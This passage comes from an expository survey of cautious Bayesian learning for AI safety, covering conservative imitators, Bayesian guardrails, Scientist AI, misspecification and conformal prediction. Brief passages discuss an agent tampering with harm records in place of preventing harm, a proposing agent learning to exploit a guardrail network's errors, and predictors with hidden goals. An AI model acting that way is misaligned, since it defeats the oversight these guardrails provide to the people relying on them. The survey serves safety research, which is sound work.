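The first limit means that questions become rare, although they need not stop. For example, if θ at step t were 1/√t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the imitator would still ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps. Each result would be uninteresting alone, because an imitator that always asked would match the demonstrator perfectly, and one that never asked would satisfy the first limit. Together, the two results imply that the imitator's probabilities converge to the demonstrator's as long as the true model remains among the kept ones.

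Two further results compare whole histories, assuming that the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. First, the divergence between the histories that the imitator and the demonstrator would produce grows no faster than t^(2/3) over t steps, so the divergence per step shrinks to zero. Second, the probability of any bad event under the imitator has an upper limit, which falls very slowly as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator. For extremely unlikely events, squaring the probability under the demonstrator divides the limit by only about eight.

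Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on an invented travel agency with three clients. For each restaurant request, the demonstrator decides on four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and feature, she says "yes" with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of her. A client quits if some other set of preferences becomes more than 100 times as likely as their own to have produced the recommendations so far.

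With a cut-off of 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 questions per run of 32,768 steps, over 20 runs with different random seeds, and no client quit. It asked on about 1.5% of steps, but most steps had no request, and every model predicts doing nothing on those steps. Requests arrive on three eighths of the steps, or about 12,300 times per run, so the imitator referred about 4% of requests.

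One run shows this caution. After 1,000 steps, the most probable model assigned a probability of 0.22 to one combination of features for the second client, but the imitator used 0.11. The lower value came from a model with about a four-millionth of the most probable model's weight, which was still far above the cut-off.

The imitator performed much better than the theorems guarantee. If all the models have equal priors, the chance that the true one ever drops below the cut-off is at most about five in a billion, which is a strong guarantee. But the limit on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Since θ can't exceed 1, the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 even without the theorem. The theorem therefore gives no useful limit on the number of questions in a run like this, and the limit on bad events is just as loose. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know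 whether a better proof exists.

### Bounding the risk of harm

An imitator needs someone who can demonstrate the whole job, whereas a *guardrail* only checks the actions that another system proposes and rejects those that are too risky. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how a guardrail can limit the true probability of harm without knowing which hypothesis about the world is true.

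One illustration is a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows who. If the members vote and the correct member is in the minority, the committee may approve a harmful action. If the committee instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, the true probability can't be higher, because the correct member is on the committee. Real hypotheses are not equally plausible, so the guardrail takes the highest value only among those with enough posterior weight, using the same cut-off rule as the imitator.

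| Posterior | Predicted probability of harm | Posterior divided by the total down to this rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.01 |

For these three invented hypotheses, the averaged probability of harm is about 0.012. A cut-off of 0.05 keeps the first two as plausible, and the higher of their probabilities of harm is 0.02. A cut-off of 0.005 keeps all three, which raises the highest probability to 0.9. A guardrail that rejects an action when this highest probability is above 0.05 would approve the action with the first cut-off and reject it with the second.

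The worst plausible value can be lower than the average. If the second hypothesis had predicted a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.02, the worst value at a cut-off of 0.05 would be 0.002. The average would still be about 0.01, because it includes a small contribution from the third hypothesis, which the cut-off excludes. So this guardrail is only pessimistic when its cut-off is low.

Proving the committee argument requires showing that the true hypothesis stays above the cut-off. Bengio and colleagues first consider independent observations from a fixed source. If the hypotheses make distinct predictions and the true one has a nonzero prior, its posterior converges to 1, so after some number of observations it remains the highest. The guardrail selects the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm. Once the true hypothesis has the highest posterior, the selected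 hypothesis must predict at least as much harm as the true one, because its product is at least as large and its posterior is no higher.

This proof is valid but not very useful. It applies only once the most probable hypothesis is the true one, and by then the guardrail could simply use that hypothesis. The result also gives no way to tell when that point has come. The guarantee doesn't cover any benefit of the extra caution before then.

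The much stronger result for dependent data covers observations that affect one another, including those that result from a system's own actions. If the true hypothesis generates the data, the expected value of 1 divided by its posterior never rises from one observation to the next. Bengio and colleagues compare this quantity to the price of a share that never makes money on average. The chance that such a price ever reaches 100 times what you paid is at most 1%, because otherwise you could profit on average by buying the share and selling it if it reached that price. So with probability at least 99%, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below a hundredth of its prior.

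Any cut-off below that level keeps the true hypothesis, because the weights of the hypotheses down to any rank sum to at most 1. In general, if α is less than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the worst plausible value is at least the true probability of harm at every step and for every proposed action. The same reasoning gives the guarantee that the imitator keeps the true model.

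#### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions, each with a random list of ten features. A hidden vector, drawn uniformly from 1,024 possibilities, determines which features bring reward. The agent prefers actions with high expected rewards, but if a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The agent therefore has an incentive to choose dangerous actions, as a company might when safety conflicts with profit. Each episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes for each setting.

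With a very low cut-off, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a cut-off near 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate cut-offs, it performed much like a guardrail that used the averaged probability of harm, and sometimes worse, with both more explosions and less reward. The guardrail for independent data, whose assumptions don't hold here, was about as conservative as the one with a low cut-off.

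The test's setup favored averaging over the worst-case rule. The experimenters drew the hidden vector from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the averaged probability of harm was correct given the data. The test can't show how much the worst-case rule protects against harm when the prior is wrong, and that protection is the main reason to use the rule.

The test also shows how easily people can misread the guarantee. It concerns how often the worst plausible value is at least as high as the true probability of harm. With high cut-offs, this happened more often than the proof required, but only because of the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, high cut-offs usually gave an estimate that was too low.

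A lenient threshold isn't safe even if the probability of harm is estimated perfectly. A guardrail using the true hypothesis still failed to prevent many explosions when it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of harm. Over twenty-five actions with a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one harm is about 93%.

### Choosing the cut-off, and paying for caution

Both guarantees need a cut-off below the prior of the true hypothesis, but nobody knows that prior in advance. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting the cut-off a few orders of magnitude below an estimate of the prior, though they say they have no general guidance on how to estimate it. If the estimate is too high, the true hypothesis can drop out and the guarantees no longer apply. If it is too low, the learner considers more of the improbable hypotheses and asks more questions.

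The estimate may also have to be extremely small. Cohen and colleagues suggest, as one option, a prior that depends on program length, like Solomonoff's. Under that prior, a demonstrator whose shortest program takes 1,000 bits, about two short sentences of text, would have a prior probability of around 10⁻³⁰¹. The cut-off has to shrink along with the prior, so the limit on questions grows with the fourth power of 1/w, where w is the true model's prior. Halving w multiplies the limit by about 16.

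Letting the demonstrator take every action for a while helps. If half of the models confidently predict one action and the other half predict another, a single observation nearly doubles the true model's posterior, which can then serve as the new prior. This helps much less if each rival differs from the true model on only one occasion, because each observation then removes only one rival, as with the codes for the lock.

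A dangerous rival might copy the demonstrator exactly until some future date and then do something harmful, as "grue" matches "green" until time t. If this rival starts with 99 times the true model's prior, it will still have 99 times the true model's posterior when the date arrives. An imitator that averaged the two models would then take the harmful action with probability 0.99. The conservative imitator asks the demonstrator instead, because the true model gives the action a probability of zero, and the answer eliminates the rival. This is the best argument for the minimum rule, but it depends on the true model being above the cut-off. If the rivals outweigh the true model by a factor of more than 1/α, the imitator drops it and can follow the rivals.

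For the guardrail, Bengio and colleagues describe a rival hypothesis that could arise in any system that learns about harm from records. The true hypothesis is about when harm occurs, and the rival is about when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, both make the same predictions, so their posterior odds stay equal to their prior odds. If the recording ever fails, the data will favor the rival, because the data are the records. A system could then meet the rival's criterion for avoiding harm by interfering with the records instead of preventing harm.

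With a low enough cut-off, the guardrail is very likely to keep both hypotheses until the first failure. If the true hypothesis counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper. This answer is reasonable, but the guardrail has to succeed the first time, because after a failure the records no longer come from the true hypothesis and the proof that its posterior stays high no longer applies.

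Caution can also stop all action. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, since some simple hypotheses might fit a data set of any size and still predict harm from harmless actions. When the imitator is cautious, it asks a question, and the answer gives it new evidence. A guardrail that only rejects actions may get no such evidence. In the earlier example with a cut-off of 0.005, the third hypothesis causes the guardrail to reject the action. If nobody ever takes the action and no other data bear on the third hypothesis, that hypothesis keeps its posterior of 0.01, and the guardrail rejects the action forever. Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior, which would make the guardrail more like the imitator.

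In practice, finding the plausible hypotheses and then the most pessimistic one is much harder than estimating an averaged prediction, and a full hypothesis about the world may be too large to handle at all. Bengio and colleagues also point out that if a neural network estimates the bound, the agent that proposes actions might learn to find the network's errors.

### Scientist AI

A guardrail for powerful AI systems would need hypotheses about almost everything those systems could affect. It would also need to be trustworthy, because a predictor with a stake in the outcome could understate the risk of an action it favored. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called *Scientist AI* to meet both needs. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would represent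 their uncertainty explicitly, and neither would have goals in the world.

Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for the system: helping human scientists, helping researchers build more capable AI safely, and acting as a guardrail. As a guardrail, it would calculate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause various kinds of harm, and block the action if the risk exceeded a limit people had set. They expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more power should bring the system closer to that solution. A prediction can influence its own outcome, as when an election forecast changes votes. To avoid this, they suggest asking the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. They make these arguments without equations.

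*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for one component, the Predictor, which estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. In the paper, a Predictor is honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the model class and the data, and not on the answers' consequences, so an honest Predictor can still be wrong.

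Two parts of the design are supposed to produce this honesty, and the first is how the training data is written. If someone writes online that a bridge is safe, the data would record that this person made this claim on this date. The statement "the bridge is safe" would be a separate hypothesis, whose probability the Predictor has to infer. The aim is to make the Predictor estimate what is true instead of what people would say. This distinction between an event and a record of it also caused trouble for the guardrail above. Bengio and colleagues describe what software that converts the data would have to do but don't provide a finished algorithm. Writing a statement in the syntax of a fact also doesn't guarantee that the Predictor gives it the intended meaning, which has to come from the wider pattern of evidence.

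The second part is *consequence-invariant* training, which uses only the fixed data set and the prior, and never rewards a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. This excludes reinforcement learning that rewards particular future states of the world, and training on user approval, which can teach a chatbot to flatter people.

A guardrail compares the predicted risk of harm from releasing an answer with the predicted risk from saying nothing, and withholds the answer if the log-odds of harm rise by more than a set amount. Because this limits the relative increase rather than the probability itself, a guardrail that allowed a tenfold rise in the odds would block an answer that raised the risk from 1 in a million to 20 in a million, but release one that raised it from 20% to 50%. The predicted risks are the Predictor's estimates of posterior probabilities, which average over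 hypotheses, rather than the worst plausible value from the 2024 bound.

The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, defined as one that would cause harm with a probability above a set threshold even with the guardrail in place. The proof needs several conditions, and they differ in how well established they are:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Under the stated conditions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor | Proved |
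| Dangerous Predictors are very rare among the possible ones | Supported by informal arguments and assumed in the proof |
| Training doesn't steer toward the dangerous ones | Made plausible by consequence-invariance and assumed in the proof |
| Software can separate claims from facts reliably enough | A requirement for the design |
| The posterior recognizes the real dangers | Outside the theorem |

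The argument depends mostly on the rarity assumption. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that predictors with goals of their own occupy an exponentially small volume in the space of all predictors. Bengio and colleagues reason that a Predictor could cause serious harm despite the guardrail only if it underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If this took 30 particular errors, each with an independent 1 in 10 chance, the probability of all 30 occurring together would be 10⁻³⁰.

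The numbers are only an illustration, but the argument depends on the errors being close to independent. If one flaw in the network could cause all 30 errors, the chance of the whole pattern would be the chance of that flaw, which might be far higher than the chance of 30 independent errors. Consequence-invariant training removes an obvious reason for such a pattern to develop, but that doesn't prove that a trained network's errors are independent enough. Networks that learn from the same data often make the same mistakes.

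LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit for this research, announced the framework in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calling it "a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI". The theorem is narrower. It covers harm from goals that arise inside the Predictor. It doesn't cover people who misuse honest predictions, ordinary mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or an agent that someone builds with the Predictor as a component.

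The theorem also measures harm by the Bayesian posterior, not by the real world. Bengio and colleagues make this choice openly, and it simplifies the problem considerably, because the Predictor only has to match a target that the prior and the data already determine. More computing power can therefore improve safety in the theorem's sense without new data. But if the posterior assigns almost no probability to a real danger, the guardrail can approve a dangerous answer even when the Predictor matches the posterior perfectly, and the theorem will still be true.

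## When the hypotheses or the prior are wrong

Without realizability, a learner can become confident in a wrong prediction, and the hypotheses it still finds plausible then no longer disagree about it. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, but the learner considers only two hypotheses for this probability, 0.4 and 0.8, and starts with equal priors. The table shows its beliefs if exactly 60% of the tosses land heads.

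| Tosses | Posterior of 0.4 | Predicted probability of heads | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | almost 1 | 0.40 | almost 0 |

The prediction is exactly right at first, by luck, and the data make it worse. Each head doubles the odds in favor of 0.8, and each tail triples the odds in favor of 0.4. After 600 heads and 400 tails, the odds in favor of 0.4 are 3⁴⁰⁰/2⁶⁰⁰, or about 17 billion to one, which is a log odds of 23.6. The learner now expects more tails than heads and sees no reason to ask anyone. (The number of heads varies between runs, and about one run in five favors 0.8 after 1,000 tosses. That is wrong too.)

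The cautious rules from the previous section don't help here. Suppose heads means harm, and a guardrail uses the highest probability of harm among hypotheses whose posterior probability is above one in a million. After about 590 tosses, it drops the hypothesis that heads has probability 0.8, so its worst-case estimate falls to 0.4, which is below the true probability.

Berk proved the general result in 1966. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, review it for a finite class. The observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution p*, and every hypothesis has a nonzero prior. With probability 1, the posterior then concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest *relative entropy* from the truth:

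D(p* ‖ h) = Σ p*(y) ln [p*(y) / p(y | h)]

For the coin, the relative entropy is 0.081 for the hypothesis 0.4 and 0.105 for 0.8. The difference of 0.0236 per toss gives the log odds of 23.6 after 1,000 tosses. With enough tosses, nearly all the probability goes to the hypothesis with the lowest relative entropy. That is the true hypothesis if the class contains it, because its relative entropy is zero, and otherwise the hypothesis closest to the truth, however far away it is.

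When two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior doesn't settle on either, but at any given time it usually favors one strongly. Suppose a coin is fair and the two hypotheses are that it lands heads with probability 0.4 or 0.6. The log odds between them follow a random walk, and after 1,000 tosses, nearly three quarters of runs give one of the two a posterior above 99%.

Classes with a continuous parameter behave similarly. According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), the posterior narrows to a bell curve around the closest parameter value, but its width no longer matches how much the estimate varies from one data set to another. Suppose a learner estimates an average, assuming the measurements have a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 2. The estimate is centered correctly, but the learner's 95% intervals contain the true average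 only 67% of the time. More data narrows the intervals without raising that percentage. In models with a fixed number of parameters, the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, but Jewson points out that the effect of a wrong model generally does not.

The hypothesis closest in relative entropy may also not be the one anyone wants. Relative entropy heavily penalizes a hypothesis for giving a low probability to something that happens, so a few odd data points can determine which hypothesis is closest. If 99 measurements are near 0 and a faulty one reads 1,000, a learner that assumes bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 1 will conclude that the average is 10, give or take 0.1, even though no measurement was near 10. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) warns that the closest parameter may not be meaningful when the data contain outliers.

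If all hypotheses give definite answers, misspecification can at least cause an obvious failure. Suppose the tank learner has only the sunshine and "at least one" hypotheses. Both predict "Soviet" for a sunny American tank, so the learner doesn't ask for the label. If someone corrects it anyway, both likelihoods drop to 0, and Bayes' rule divides 0 by 0. But most practical models allow for some mislabeled examples, and this hides the failure. If each hypothesis allows a 1% chance that a label is wrong, the correction has a likelihood of 0.01 under both, and the posterior stays the same. Even ten such corrections, which have a probability of 10⁻²⁰ under either hypothesis, don't change the posterior, because it only compares the hypotheses with one another.

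### When the class is rich enough but the prior is bad

A learner can also fail when its class contains a good hypothesis. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, compared ordinary neural networks, which use only the most probable weights, with networks that average over many settings of their weights. They sampled these settings from the posterior with an accurate but very computationally intensive method. On clean photographs, an averaged network was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary one. On heavily pixelated photographs, the averaged network was 44% accurate and the ordinary one 69%.

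The cause is easiest to see in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which some pixels near the border are always black. A black pixel has the value 0, so its weight has no effect on predictions about the training images, and the likelihood is the same for every value of that weight. If the prior treats the weight as independent of the others, its posterior is therefore the same as its prior. When a corrupted image has nonzero pixels there, the averaged network multiplies them by weights drawn at random from the prior. An ordinary network sets these weights to zero, where the prior is highest, so those pixels don't affect its predictions.

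The random weights cancel out in the average if the model is linear, but not in most neural networks, which contain units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise (*ReLU* units). Suppose the other inputs to such a unit sum to zero, and a newly lit pixel adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The unit's average output is then about 0.4 instead of 0, because the negative amounts no longer cancel the positive ones.

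Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any linear dependency among the inputs. If some weighted sum of pixels is constant in the training data, the corresponding combination of weights keeps its prior distribution. In one test, they added noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. This greatly reduced the averaged network's accuracy but hardly affected the ordinary network's. When they added noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two networks were about equally robust.

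They regard this as a separate problem from misspecification. The hypothesis class contains a reasonable solution, since the ordinary network found one, but the posterior fails to narrow.

A posterior that stays wide is partly useful to a learner that can ask a person. The tank photographs also contain a linear dependency, because tank type and sunshine always occur together. The data therefore can't determine the difference between the weights on those two features, so the hypotheses disagree about a sunny American tank, and the learner should report that disagreement. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether an averaged network was confidently wrong about a corrupted digit or uncertain about it.

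To fix the accuracy problem, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that gives first-layer weights a low variance along directions where the training inputs hardly vary. This improved accuracy on many kinds of corruption, although the averaged network still did worse than the ordinary one on photographs with altered contrast. The new prior can also make unfamiliar inputs harder to flag. If no training photograph has snow in it, the prior makes the network almost ignore snow, whether or not snow matters, so the hypotheses won't disagree about the first snowy picture.

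### Uncertainty doesn't have to rise far from the data

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that Bayes' rule does not guarantee that a Bayesian neural network will be uncertain about inputs unlike its training data, although people often assume it will be. In their thought experiment, there are only two hypotheses, which differ at every input, and one of them is true. Data from a small region are enough to identify the true one, and the learner then has no epistemic uncertainty, even about inputs far from the data. Its confidence is justified here, but would not be if the real function changed outside that region in a way that neither hypothesis allows.

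The squared-exponential kernel gives the behavior people expect because its variance starts at the same value everywhere and falls only near data. D'Angelo and Henning show that this doesn't carry over to the prior implied by an ordinary ReLU network. In the extreme case of a ReLU network without constant terms, doubling the input doubles the output, so an exact measurement at x = 1 determines the function at every positive x, and the variance at x = 1,000 is zero. With the squared-exponential kernel, the variance was already back to 0.9999 at x = 3. Adding constant terms to the network weakens the link between distant inputs, but the variance still doesn't measure distance from the data.

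D'Angelo and Henning mostly used infinitely wide networks, for which the posterior can be calculated exactly, so approximation errors can't explain their results. Networks of moderate width gave similar results. In an experiment with handwritten digits, an ordinary test digit had much higher uncertainty than a picture of clothing.

They also argue that good generalization can conflict with high uncertainty far from the data. On data from a periodic function, a model with a prior over periodic functions had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for one with the squared-exponential kernel. But the periodic model's uncertainty also stayed low far outside the data, because its prior implies that the pattern repeats forever. Low uncertainty there is appropriate if the learner is right about how to extrapolate, but a learner that is wrong about this will be equally confident.

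Later work has confirmed the problem and mostly tried to fix it with new priors. In *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a wide ReLU network with an accurately sampled posterior showed none of the expected rise in uncertainty in regions without data. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that models with a ReLU prior were confidently wrong in the gaps between clusters of data. The functions in that prior are so simple that fitting them near the data also removes their variation in the gaps. A prior that imitates the squared-exponential kernel kept the uncertainty there, but it required choosing a length scale.

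Another approach is to put the prior directly on the network's outputs instead of its weights. This requires choosing the inputs at which to compare the network with the prior. On images, this choice strongly affects how well the network detects unfamiliar inputs, according to *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024). The designer therefore needs some idea in advance of what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

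Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, let the prior depend on the new input. With two possible answers, their formula multiplies the prior weight of each hypothesis by p(1 − p), where p is the probability it gives to "yes" at the new input. This factor is about 25 times larger for a hypothesis that predicts 0.5 than for one that predicts 0.99. The method therefore favors hypotheses that are unsure about the new input, as far as the training labels allow, and Slavutsky and Blei report much better uncertainty estimates on shifted data. But it can only amplify disagreement that already exists among the hypotheses. If they all predict 0.99, the factor is the same for each and the overall prediction stays at 0.99.

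### Checking predictions against the data

Taylor and colleagues wanted a learner that would notice patterns none of its hypotheses can model well, and flag the predictions that might be less accurate as a result. For the coin, a simple check is enough. The hypothesis 0.4 predicts 400 heads in 1,000 tosses with a standard deviation of 15.5, so 600 heads is 12.9 standard deviations above the prediction. The posterior can't show this mismatch because it only compares 0.4 with 0.8.

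A check finds only the kind of error it tests for. Suppose a coin alternates perfectly between heads and tails, but a learner assumes the tosses are independent and fair. The number of heads will match what the learner predicts, so counting heads won't reveal the error. Counting how often the same side lands twice in a row would reveal it quickly, but only if someone thinks to check that.

The more serious limitation is that these checks need data from the situations that matter. The sunshine hypothesis predicts every label in the army's photographs perfectly, so it passes any check on them. Checks are therefore much better at detecting misspecification that affects familiar inputs than mistakes that appear only after a distribution shift. They could catch such mistakes if people regularly labeled a random sample of the cases the learner handles alone, although rare kinds of input might take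 a long time to appear.

A *sensitivity analysis* replaces the model with slightly different ones to see how much the conclusions change. Jewson describes informal versions, in which analysts try whatever alternatives come to mind, and formal ones that define a whole neighborhood of models. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) takes the worst case over all distributions within a relative entropy of ε from the model. Around a prediction of 0.4, a radius of 0.081 gives an interval from about 0.21 to 0.6, which just reaches the truth. That radius equals the distance between the model and the truth, which a learner with a wrong model doesn't know. The interval also doesn't shrink as data accumulate, so a learner that asks whenever the interval is wide will ask forever, even if the model is right.

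### A hypothesis for everything else

A partial remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis, which stands for "none of the above". It has to assign some probability to the data, or Bayes' rule can't update it. Suppose the coin learner's catch-all is that every toss is 50–50, and it starts with odds of a million to one against it. Its relative entropy from the truth is only 0.020, so it overtakes the hypothesis 0.4 after about 230 tosses. Its prediction of 0.5 is still wrong, but its high posterior warns that the other hypotheses have failed.

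The same catch-all does not help with the tanks. The ordinary hypotheses fit every training photograph, while the catch-all gives each label a probability of 0.5, so its weight halves with each photograph. If it starts at 0.01, it falls to around 10⁻³² after 100 photographs, which is too small to affect the prediction for the first sunny American tank. One could design a catch-all that fits the labels so far and gives every other label a probability of 0.5, but then it would also make predictions for ordinary new photographs less certain. To be useful, it would need a way to distinguish ordinary new photographs from unusual ones, which was the original problem.

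*Ambiguity Detection*, an untested proposal posted online, comes close to this idea. It would train a classifier to label most possible inputs "unknown" by penalizing both the volume of input space it assigns to known classes and the complexity of their boundaries. The post describes measuring this volume for images as intractable and suggests some approximations. Volume also may not reflect meaning, since a photograph of an American tank in sunshine may be closer in pixel values to the training photographs than one of a Soviet tank from a new angle.

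### Learning more slowly

A *tempered posterior* raises the likelihood to a power w below 1, so each observation counts for less. This can correct a posterior's width. In the example with the wrong standard deviation, w = 1/4 doubles the intervals' width and restores their 95% coverage. But tempering doesn't change which hypothesis is closest. With w = 0.1, the coin learner gives the hypothesis 0.4 a posterior of 0.91 after 1,000 tosses, and after 10,000 it is as confident as the ordinary learner was after 1,000. Bervoets and colleagues confirm that this kind of rule behaves the same in the long run as ordinary Bayesian updating.

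They show that the learner does better if, after each observation, it moves only part of the way from its old beliefs to the Bayesian update, with steps that shrink over time, for example as 1/n. With a finite class and independent data, the averaged prediction then converges to the best possible mixture of the hypotheses instead of the best single one. For the coin, that is an equal mixture of 0.4 and 0.8, which predicts 0.6. Starting from equal weights, a full Bayesian update would move the weight on the 0.4 hypothesis to 1/3 after a head and to 3/4 after a tail. The average is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.5, so the weights stay equal on average.

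This rule corrects the prediction, but the hypotheses still disagree, with 0.12 bits of mutual information. A learner that flags disagreement would therefore keep asking about a coin that it already predicts as well as possible. If the coin landed heads 90% of the time, no mixture of 0.4 and 0.8 could match it. The rule would then settle on 0.8, and the warning would disappear again even though the prediction would be wrong.

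### Weaker versions of realizability

A KWIK learner sees labels only when it asks for them, so misspecification is especially hard for it to discover. If it had only the sunshine and "at least one" hypotheses, it would call every sunny American tank "Soviet" and never see a label that showed the mistake.

In 2011, Szita and Szepesvári proposed an *agnostic* version of KWIK learning that tolerates some cases where the true function is not among the hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues report that the number of labels it needs may be exponential in the number of variables, even for linear functions. With 20 variables, a learner needs at most 20 labels if the function is truly linear and the labels are exact, but it would need about a million if the number doubled with each variable.

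Small deviations are troublesome because they add up. In the earlier example of route costs, the learner worked out an unseen cost by subtracting one known cost from another. If each cost can differ from the best linear rule by up to 1, the calculated cost can be wrong by up to 3. Longer chains of reasoning accumulate more error, so the learner has to ask about inputs whose answers it could otherwise have worked out.

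Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has studied *partial models*, which predict some things and leave others open. A partial model can be true even when no complete model in the class is. For example, if the only complete models put a coin's probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.8, both can be false while "the probability is between 0.5 and 0.7" is true. In one version, a learner may predict several labels, and the prediction counts as correct if it includes the right label and none that the true partial model rules out. In another, the learner chooses the action whose worst case is best, over the possibilities that a model leaves open.

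This is an attractive way to weaken the realizability assumption, since a learner can describe the part of the world it understands without specifying the rest. But the least informative partial model, "anything can happen", is always true and therefore useless. The learner has to favor more specific models until the data refute them, and the training data may lack the kind of input that would refute a specific false model. Kosoy has proved limits on the number of mistakes for the version with several labels, but she says her attempts to find efficient algorithms for building up models piece by piece haven't produced much so far.

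### A grain of truth

The MIRI talk on the 2016 agenda considers a learner whose prior Q over functions is wrong, while some unknown prior P is right. It assumes that for every function f:

Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k

Q then contains a grain of truth, meaning that it is a mixture in which P has a weight of 1/k. If P puts all its probability on one true function, the assumption only requires that function to have a prior of at least 1/k.

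The assumption limits the learner's total loss. The probability that a prior gives to a series of labels is the sum of the probabilities of all the functions that produce them, so Q gives any series at least 1/k times the probability that P gives it. Taking logarithms:

−ln Q(labels) ≤ −ln P(labels) + ln k

The left side is the learner's total logarithmic loss over the series, so this loss exceeds that of a learner who started with the right prior by at most ln k. For k = 1,000, the excess is at most 6.9, however long the series is. If one definite function is true, a learner that always gives its more probable answer then makes at most nine mistakes, because each mistake adds at least ln 2, or 0.69, to its loss.

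The limit on total loss doesn't prevent a single mistake from being disastrous. Giving the right answer a probability of 1 in 1,000 adds about 6.9 to the loss, so the learner can reach the limit in one case by being 99.9% sure of the wrong answer. Logarithmic loss depends only on the probability the learner gave the right answer, so a harmless mistake can add as much loss as one that starts a war.

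A learner that can ask a person does better if it knows k. If there is one definite true function, the right answer always has a probability of at least 1/k, because a lower probability would exceed the loss allowance in a single prediction. The learner therefore makes no mistakes if it answers only when the alternative has a probability below 1/k. Each question adds at least about 1/k to its total loss. For k = 1,000, that is 0.001 per question out of an allowance of 6.9, so the learner asks at most about 6,900 questions. However, nobody knows k in practice, and no finite k exists for the misspecified coin, where the learner's excess loss grows by about 0.081 per toss and reaches 82 after 1,000 tosses.

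MIRI's initial results suggested that a learner could do well under this assumption while avoiding catastrophes, at least in some settings, but the talk describes the research as unfinished.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* does not need a correct prior or hypothesis class. It turns any model's output into a set of plausible answers and guarantees how often that set contains the right one. For a 90% guarantee, the method takes, say, 99 labeled examples that the model did not train on. It scores each example as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, and uses the 90th-lowest score as a threshold. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

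The guarantee requires the old and new examples to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

This works even for the learner that assigns probability 1 to the hypothesis 0.4. It gives each head a score of 0.6 and each tail a score of 0.4. Since about 60% of tosses land heads, the threshold is almost certain to be 0.6, which puts both heads and tails in every set. The learner no longer makes confident mistakes. But it would also output both answers for a coin known to be fair, because the sets don't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

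*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses these sets to decide when to ask a person. If the set contains one answer, the model gives it. If it contains several, the system usually sends the case to the person who has been most accurate at telling those answers apart. On a collection of small photographs, this approach was about as accurate as standard methods of learning to defer, but used 1,500 labels per person instead of 50,000.

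However, the guarantee is only an average over all cases. In the earlier example, where one in 200 scans shows a tumor, a system that always outputs the set "no tumor" has 99.5% coverage while missing every tumor. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the cases that the model answers alone. With 95% coverage, if half of the sets contain a single answer and all the errors occur among them, 10% of the model's own answers are wrong. Taylor and colleagues also consider 95% coverage insufficient for systems in which even one error could be highly undesirable.

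They also point out that exchangeability is only slightly weaker than assuming that all examples come independently from the same source. The tank photographs violate exchangeability. If the 99 examples come from the army's two days, a classifier that relies on sunshine gets almost perfect scores on all of them, so the threshold is close to zero. The prediction set for an American tank photographed in sunshine then contains only "Soviet".

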